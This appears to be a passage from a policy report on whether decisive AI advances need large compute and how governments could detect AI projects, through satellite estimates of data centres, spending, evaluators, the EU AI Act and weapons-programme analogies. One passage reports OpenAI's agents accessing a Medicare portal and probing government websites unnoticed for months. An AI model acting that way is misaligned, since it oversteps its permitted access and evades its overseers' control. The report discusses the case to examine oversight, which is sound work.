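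*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes compute-dependent advances, whose benefits appear mainly at large scale, from compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. It classifies the transformer as compute-dependent and FlashAttention as compute-independent.

Small tests can mislead researchers, as happened with scaling laws. In 2020, OpenAI researchers studied how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, and recommended putting relatively little into data. Later researchers found that the recommendation was wrong, partly because the OpenAI team had used models that were too small. In the range the team tested, the mistaken rule and the correct one gave similar results. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, a developer following the mistaken rule would have needed about 3.7 times as much compute as one following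 the correct rule.

The transformer is a weaker example than it seems, because its inventors did not need a frontier training run to see that it was good. Its estimated advantage was already large at the scale of 2017. Researchers needed large runs to learn how far the method would go, so a small group might recognise a promising method without knowing that it is decisive. Nobody knows how many decisive methods researchers have abandoned after disappointing small tests, because those methods were never tried at scale.

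Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones quite well. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is at most 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about 38 days. But OpenAI was working with a method it already understood. Choosing between unfamiliar methods is harder, because each may improve with scale at a different rate.

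### How much frontier laboratories spend on experiments

Frontier AI companies clearly think that experiments are worth a great deal of compute. According to Denain and Wu, roughly 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released, rather than to final training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion in total compute spending for 2026, roughly triple the year before. If research and training still take about half, as they did in 2025, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on them.

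Heavy spending on compute does not prove that the research needs it. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to economise, and it may lose more by falling several weeks behind a competitor than it would save through careful design. The two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's comparison spent $141 million and $216 million on research and development compute over about a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. They produced respectable models, although they could learn from what the leaders had already tried.

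Economists ask whether compute and research labour are substitutes, so that a team with better ideas can manage with fewer experiments, or complements, so that more thinking eventually stops helping without more compute. Most of this work is about whether automated AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips, but a clever team with few computers faces much the same problem.

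Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptical case with a standard formula for production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The value of ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose compute stays at its present level, so K = 1, while labour increases without limit. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α at one half, that gives these ceilings:

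| ρ | Greatest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

An estimate from American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold without more chips.

Forethought doubts that the comparison holds. Studies of factories usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of more intelligent ones. AI researchers can also test small models and extrapolate, whereas a manufacturer can't learn much from a washing machine a thousandth of the normal size. Better algorithms also allow researchers to run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown faster than the world's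 supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that supply could support has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress apparently hasn't slowed as a result, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments close to frontier size count.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would become a serious limit only after research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite this limit, software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, a wide range because so little has been measured.

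Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily compute and staff substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the two inputs are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

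Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour were good substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford, the elasticity fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements. The results differ because a single computing operation became much cheaper over the period, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

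The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. They warn that this could seriously distort the second model, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI suggests that research used several times as much compute as the final training runs. A wrong ratio could alter the estimated elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

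A year later, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed this evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) and called it mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments must grow that fast.

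*TasteVal* (2026) compared how efficiently AI systems use compute when they choose and run machine-learning experiments. One version directly measured how much compute extra thinking saves by preventing Anthropic's Opus 5.0 from going idle while an experiment ran. The model had to keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for abandoning a run. It became about 1.4 times as compute-efficient, but the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect, and even a doubling would not bring frontier research within reach of a small team.

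Thinking also takes compute when an AI does it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that runs their experiments as separate inputs, either of which could become scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If thinking can replace experiments, the owners of the largest data centres will then be able to do the most thinking. A small human team would have its best chance of finding a decisive insight before AI systems reach that level.

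All these estimates come from methods with enormous final training runs. The frontier-sized experiments Whitfill and Wu had in mind cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For the system Byrnes describes, a full-sized experiment of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take ten H100s about two months and cost about $28,000, so a group with $1 million could afford about 35 of them. If he is right about the finished system, the evidence for a compute bottleneck in language models does not show that his hypothetical inventors would face one. The compute needed for discovery therefore depends partly on how much the finished system needs, and Carlsmith's range for that spans a factor of 10,000.

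### Breakthroughs on modest hardware

Two of the most important advances in modern AI began on a few chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. They trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, using 1.2 million labelled images. The cards' memory and the time the researchers were willing to wait limited the network's size, and they expected faster hardware to improve the results.

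The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The total compute in Barnett's table is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of what GPT-4's training run used. Sixteen H100s could repeat all of those experiments in under two hours.

These cases show that a method can work with little compute before anyone builds a large version, and that a regulator who watched only large training runs would have missed both inventions. But they don't show that dangerous capabilities can also appear first at small scale, since AlexNet sorted photographs and the first transformers translated sentences. The abilities that now worry governments appeared after companies had spent years and billions of dollars scaling up the same designs. Neither case is a precedent for the stronger claim Byrnes needs, that the method and its most powerful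 abilities would arrive on small hardware at nearly the same time.

Where the inventors work also affects whether a government could learn of an insight early. AlexNet came from a university, but the transformer came from Google, which had some of the largest data centres in the world, even though the researchers used only one machine. A government that supervised large companies might have known about the transformer early, but would have had little reason to treat it as more important than the other papers Google published that year.

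Investors don't seem to expect the next breakthrough to be cheap. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects a new age of research to follow. By November 2025 his company had raised $3 billion, enough to pay for about six training runs at Grok 4's estimated cost. This funding is weak evidence about what a new method requires, because the money could instead pay for salaries, long-term independence or many medium-sized experiments. But a laboratory with billions of dollars is still very different from Yudkowsky's basement.

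### How new a new paradigm has to be

Some sceptics accept that AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far away. The writer Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He arranges past discoveries as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. He thinks the important question is how far back AGI and today's language models share a common ancestor.

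Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Even prominent critics of language models usually want to keep some of the current methods. As Alexander reads them, Yann LeCun believes the first AGI may use deep learning without being a language model, and Gary Marcus believes it will combine deep learning with something else.

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a period that has lasted a years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he counts as sixteen years old, the figures are sixteen years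 and about five.

This is a weak basis for predicting a date, because it uses one interval at a time and depends on which discoveries count as landmarks. But it undermines the inference from "a new paradigm is necessary" to "AGI is remote".

Alexander notes that developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and attributes most of that time to scaling up. Companies now have the chips, so they could scale up a new method quickly. He expects them to keep enlarging language models as long as this works. If it stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already had until one succeeded, and progress would continue from about the same level. On this account, the new paradigm would first become powerful inside an existing data centre.

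The claim that decisive insights need much compute is most plausible for a close relative of today's models, which would probably run on the same chips and benefit from similar scale. It is less plausible for a learning method that shares little with them beyond neural networks. There is also a tension in the argument, because if the large companies avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, they leave more of the search to universities and small groups with fewer chips. Forethought raises the possibility that a shortage of compute would push researchers toward a different paradigm, perhaps one in which AI systems design their successors explicitly and hardly train them.

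### Observations that would move each side

A general learner built from scratch on a few dozen chips would be strong evidence for the small-team view, provided it mastered unfamiliar, complicated tasks about as quickly as a person and without imitating a larger model's output. Success at one narrow skill, such as chess, would be much weaker evidence. The view would also gain support if frontier companies' most valuable ideas turned out to have already stood out in very small experiments, or if a company kept making steady progress after its compute stopped growing.

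The case for compute governance would be stronger if company records contained many ideas that had failed small tests and later succeeded in large ones. It would also be stronger if the typical innovation did reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 and smaller versions of the experiments gave misleading results. The strongest support would come from a brain-like method that worked poorly at first and needed thousands of chips, which is the order of events Greenblatt expects.

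Outsiders can't currently check most of this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much compute limits their progress. These reports would need to include how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They could largely settle the question for language models, but would reveal much less about a method that no reporting company uses. The best evidence about such a method would be the hardware requirements of its first partial version.

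## What outsiders can detect: data centres, the work inside them, and small teams

Outsiders can estimate the computing power of a large data centre from satellite images, usually to within a factor of two. They know much less about what its users run there. A small team working on a few machines may give them no physical evidence.

### Estimating a data centre from its cooling

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute finds and measures large data centres. Its researchers begin with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio also turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and compared the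 buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

Three visible features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, usually on the roof or beside the building; rows of backup generators; and a nearby electrical substation. Because diesel generators pollute the air, American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the generators' number and size, the planned buildings and the owner.

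The researchers then work from heat to chips:

1. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of several hundred cooling products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity.
2. They divide that capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment.
3. They infer which chips the owner probably installed from estimates of who bought which chips, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use.
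4. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. This gives the number of chips.
5. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and convert the total to H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia and estimates 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 76% of an H100's speed, the 910Cs alone are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Xataka also reports two checks on the power estimate. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet operating, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts. The substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230.

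Based on manufacturers' specifications, the cooling estimate could be up to a factor of two too high or too low, because an operator can run the same unit at different settings. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could obtain, and it thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document implied about 212. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on this reference data, so the agreement is not an independent test.

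The later steps also introduce errors. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first two Omaha buildings has only 79 megawatts of IT power, well under half of that cooling capacity. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

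The type of chip matters as much as the power. Data for the first three sites in this table come from Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, and data for the others come from its pages on individual sites, including *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last column is calculated by division.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
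| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.80 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 provides about 2.5 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. An analyst who knew a Chinese site's exact power but wrongly assumed that it ran the latest American chips could therefore overestimate its compute by that factor.

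### How much of the world's compute is on the map

When the project began in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported the project's estimate that these sites accounted for 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. A year later the database held 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. The interval is wide because the researchers have to estimate the world's total from chip sales.

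Between a fifth and two thirds of AI compute is therefore missing from the best public map. Most of it is probably not secret. The researchers look for the largest sites first, concentrate on the United States, and generally leave out data centres that opened before 2024. They also warn that their search misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

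A site of that size is small only by the standards of 2026. At Omaha's ratio of power to chips, 100 megawatts would run about 84,000 H100-equivalents. If each delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, they would perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is almost three times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, and more than half of the estimated compute for Grok 4. The public data can therefore miss sites that could train a model near the known frontier. An intelligence agency has better images and other sources, so it presumably misses less, but outsiders can't say how much less.

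Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out* draws on the same database, which held 86 sites in September 2026, and counts only three in China. It attributes the low count to the limits of open sources and warns readers not to treat it as a measure of where compute is. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, which counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Many of these may be small, and some may never open, so comparing the two counts doesn't show what share of China's sites the database covers.

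The Chinese sites that researchers do examine are not especially hard to study. At Horinger, Epoch AI could tell from coloured streaks in the images that the cooling fans were turning, and it dated one building from a local government notice about its completion. Plans are harder to track. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that may begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, but the information comes from unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

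Public sources provide no comparable estimate of military AI compute in any country. Analysts use public permits, investors and press releases to interpret an image, and a military site may have none of these. Ownership is also an uncertain guide, because a commercial data centre could do military work without any change to the building. Strider and SCSP say that China's leaders regard AI as central to economic transformation and military modernisation, and identify 856 organisations with a stake in the country's data-centre programme.

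### Announcements, images and money

Satellite images are most useful for checking what companies say about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested them on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed soil and a marked perimeter. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the original target date was clearly unrealistic.

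Its second case is xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photographer recorded 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Residents used overhead images to enforce a legal limit, but they could do so only because they already knew where the site was and what the permit allowed.

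The Federation of American Scientists finds that such images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and poorly suited to finding new sites. The author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two sources are not fully independent. She also answers Heim and Pilz's 2024 argument that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Chips are not visible from orbit, and the table above shows why that matters. But analysts can roughly estimate power from the cooling equipment, which is often enough to tell a frontier data centre from an ordinary one.

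Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a *Financial Times* report that projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies would miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. The estimate used satellite data from SynMax, an analytics company. In 2026, the developers denied that they were behind schedule. A satellite image can show that a building has no roof, but the developer may know that it can speed up the remaining work, so only the sites meeting or missing their deadlines will settle the dispute.

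A second estimate, from the data company Sightline Climate, does not depend on judging how fast a builder can finish. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline found that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so little of that capacity could arrive on time. For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database total 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. A government that relied on announcements would have badly overestimated how much compute companies would soon have, much as American leaders once overestimated Soviet missiles.

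Companies also reveal the size of their projects when they report spending to investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in American computing infrastructure at 1.4% of the country's economic output in the first quarter, double its earlier share. In June it also projected that capital spending by those four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than they earn usually have to borrow and answer lenders' questions about their spending.

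Spending gives analysts a way to check the map. Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $725 billion could pay for at most about 19 gigawatts, more than all 99 sites had in November. The companies also spend on other things, and part of the money is for sites that will open later. Still, if analysts could find only a few gigawatts under construction while companies spent at this rate, they would know they were missing something. The check works for listed companies, but private developers publish less, and governments can put the cost in a secret budget.

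### Who uses the machines, and for what

AI companies often rent computing capacity under secret arrangements, so the owner of a data centre may not be its user. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the Omaha site but says its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site is speculative. It says only that the chips at the VNET site in Ulanqab possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States government cannot know how China uses compute unless rules require providers to identify their customers.

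Even a complete list of who uses each data centre would not reveal what work is done there. Outsiders can tell from turning fans that a site is operating, but not whether its chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering users' queries. They cannot see the training methods either, and the resulting model may be far better or worse than the amount of compute suggests.

In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, followed OpenAI's claim in September that the same model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

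Mathematicians can therefore test much of this work without access to the model. They can't learn from it how long OpenAI had the capability before publishing, how many problems the model failed to solve, or what it can do outside mathematics. OpenAI also chose what to publish and when. Until it published, outsiders couldn't tell from its data centres whether the model could do any of this work.

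OpenAI was also late to learn what its own systems had done. In June 2026, its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The company learned of this in August and reported it in September. That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer, and that the company had paused training of its latest models.

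A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have saved perhaps a month, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Someone could have learned of the access in June only if they had examined the agents' activity as it happened, or if the portal's operator had recognised the visitor, and counting chips would not have revealed it.

### Evaluators, auditors and the European Commission

One remedy is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could test models before release, so they might have known about OpenAI's mathematical results before the public did. They could also read internal records, which would give them at least a chance of noticing something like the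 Medicare access.

How much the public would learn depends on the evaluators' contracts and access. An evaluator who is barred from publishing, or whom the company can dismiss after an unwelcome finding, mostly informs the company. Evaluators who see only finished models will miss what agents do during training, and those who see only the records the company has already flagged will miss what the company missed.

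Evaluators also have to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart note that under a treaty between rival states, one side might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware could prove that the code and parameters in the test match those in use, if the chips withstood tampering. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because better instructions or more computing time might bring it out.

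Auditors usually check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police". An annual audit would probably not reveal a particular incident. It could show that a company has no reliable way to notice such incidents, which may be more useful, if the auditor has the technical skill to test the monitoring and not just read the policy on it.

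The European Commission has legal powers that neither arrangement provides. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sell models in Europe therefore risk a penalty if they refuse the Commission's demands, whereas they can withdraw a voluntary promise to admit evaluators.

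The Commission's powers cover only some AI development. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that a company keeps for internal research may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it is the most capable model in existence. The Commission also needs some reason to use these powers. The Act lets a scientific panel alert the Commission to possible risks, but the panel can only report risks it has heard about.

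Of these remedies, embedded evaluation comes closest to addressing the problem that the OpenAI cases revealed, because only it would routinely give outsiders access to unreleased models. It is also the easiest for a company to weaken or abandon. A law that gave evaluators the Commission's power to demand access, and extended that power to unreleased models, would remove much of this weakness, but it would apply only to developers that officials knew about.

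### What a small team leaves to see

None of this evidence would reveal a small team that needs only a few chips. If Byrnes's guess is right, the team's decisive training run might cost less than $7,000, too little to show up in power demand, capital spending or chip sales. Officials would have to rely on information about people and ideas.

Hiring can be informative when the people are well known. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI was public, and anyone interested in AI could follow his new company. But the researchers who make a discovery may not be famous yet. Krizhevsky was a graduate student when he built AlexNet, and an official who watched only established scientists would have missed him.

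Funding is similarly limited as evidence. The $3 billion invested in Safe Superintelligence shows that investors expect something from it, but outsiders can't tell from the investment which method the company is pursuing or whether that method works. A team that needs little hardware may never raise enough money to attract attention, because a university grant or a few engineers' savings could cover its costs.

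Publications are the best source, because researchers who work mainly with ideas often want credit for them. Byrnes expects people developing brain-like AI to post papers and code openly. Outsiders would then see the idea but not the hardware, the reverse of the situation with a secretive company that has an enormous data centre. But officials would still have to recognise which papers mattered, and in 2017 they had little reason to single out the transformer paper.

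Researchers can also reveal something when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb (David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994). The change was informative because a group of famous scientists who had published regularly all stopped at once. Leading AI companies already withhold many of their methods, so one more unpublished result tells outsiders little, and they can't notice a halt in publishing by someone who has never published.

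All of these signals also produce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 small groups are working on new learning methods and one has found a decisive method. A screening test that had a 90% chance of detecting that group and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms. Investigators would need to understand each flagged group's research well enough to tell whether its method was decisive, which the group itself might not know.

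Informants can explain what a group is doing and whether it works. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Their value depends on how many people know. If each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *p* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

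1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance is 63% for a project with 100 insiders and about 5% for a team of five. Members of a small team are also more likely to be friends who chose one another and own shares in the result. The calculation assumes that insiders recognise the danger of their work, since otherwise they would have no reason to report it.

### Enrichment after the diffusion plants

Uranium enrichment has already moved from conspicuous plants to much smaller ones. To make a bomb from uranium, engineers must raise the share of the rare isotope uranium-235. For decades the United States did this mainly by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Its K-25 plant in Tennessee was about half a mile long. Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at very high speed, later replaced diffusion. According to the World Nuclear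 Association, an industry body, diffusion uses about fifty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He argues that even developing countries may now be able to build centrifuges suitable for a weapons programme without foreign help. Nonproliferation policy was designed for a technology that was harder to build and easier to detect than centrifuges. If he is right, controls on the supply of technology cannot be the main barrier, and governments have to pay more attention to why states want the weapons.

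Outsiders found later enrichment sites largely through people and intelligence work. An Iranian opposition group publicly identified the Natanz site in 2002, and in 2009 American, British and French leaders revealed a second one at Fordow. In 2010, North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Analysts had watched the complex by satellite for years but could not see what was inside that building. Hecker's account of the visit, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), describes his surprise at how advanced the hall was.

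The comparison supports the worry that detection can fail to keep up with better methods, although it fits AI imperfectly. A centrifuge programme still needs uranium, which inspectors can weigh and track, as well as specialised parts and a sizeable staff. Few states have completed one, and no private group is known to have done so. A small AI team would use general-purpose computers and would have no equivalent of uranium, so it should be harder to detect than a centrifuge plant unless its members publish.

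### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially belonged to civilian industry. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). It employed tens of thousands of people and occupied large sites, some of which American satellites photographed. Analysts had suspicions, but a laboratory that studies a disease for a vaccine can look much like one that studies it for a weapon, and the treaty had no provision for inspections.

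Outsiders' strongest early evidence came from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a release from a military laboratory. The question stayed open until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Matthew Meselson and colleagues visited the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

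Governments learned the programme's real scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. If each of its tens of thousands of staff had a 1% chance of reporting each year, the formula above would predict hundreds of informants annually. The actual rate was far lower because the state punished disclosure, few people could travel, and most employees knew only their own part of the work.

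Size alone therefore does not guarantee that a secret gets out. A company in an open society has more reason to worry about leaks, because its employees can resign, talk to journalists and join competitors. A state project might keep its secrets much longer, even with a data centre that everyone can see. The Soviet case also suggests that a small team would be harder to detect, because both events that exposed the programme depended on its size. The programme had enough material to cause a deadly accident, and enough senior scientists that one of them eventually left.

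## How much warning each paradigm would give

A warning is useful to a government only if there is a sign that outsiders could see, somebody recognises what it means, and enough time remains to act. In the Soviet case, the satellite photographs were a sign, but for years analysts could not be sure what they meant.

If the sign appears at time S and the capability arrives at time T, the warning time is T − S. A government then loses some of that time to two delays:

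time to spare = (T − S) − time to recognise the sign − time to respond

Some responses take much longer than others. MIRI's draft treaty gives countries 120 days to bring their chips into declared sites, while the estimates Ansari cites for developing monitoring features and installing them in enough chips add up to at least five and a half years. Two years' notice would be ample time to move the chips but far too little to develop and install the monitoring features.

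### Twenty-two months at Abilene

The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how long the compute-heavy sequence can take. Construction began in June 2024, according to Crusoe (2025), the company building the site. In July, Crusoe (2024) publicly announced a 200-megawatt first phase of a 1.2-gigawatt campus. In October, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) reported that it had worked on the multibillion-dollar deal for the first two buildings.

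The first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips arrived at Stargate's Abilene site in June 2025, according to SoftBank, a Stargate partner. In July, OpenAI reported in *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* that it had begun early training and inference there. On 29 April 2026, it said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had trained GPT-5.5, its latest model, at Abilene.

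| Date | Event | Months before the April 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Construction begins | 22 |
| July 2024 | Crusoe announces the site | 21 |
| October 2024 | Lawyers report the deal for the first phase | 18 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | 15 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe announces that work has begun on six more buildings | 13 |
| June 2025 | First GB200 racks arrive | 10 |
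| July 2025 | OpenAI reports early training and inference | 9 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene | 0 |

Builders were on site a month before the public announcement and seven months before the best-known investment plan. Because projects don't always move from plan to permits to construction in that order, Epoch AI accepts either local permits or visible land clearing as evidence that a project has begun. It also assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is complete, so an analyst who first notices a site at that stage has about five months of warning.

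Construction times vary between sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction began. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate that xAI's Colossus 2 reached 200 megawatts in six months, compared with about fifteen months for similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Companies in a hurry can therefore greatly shorten the warning that construction gives.

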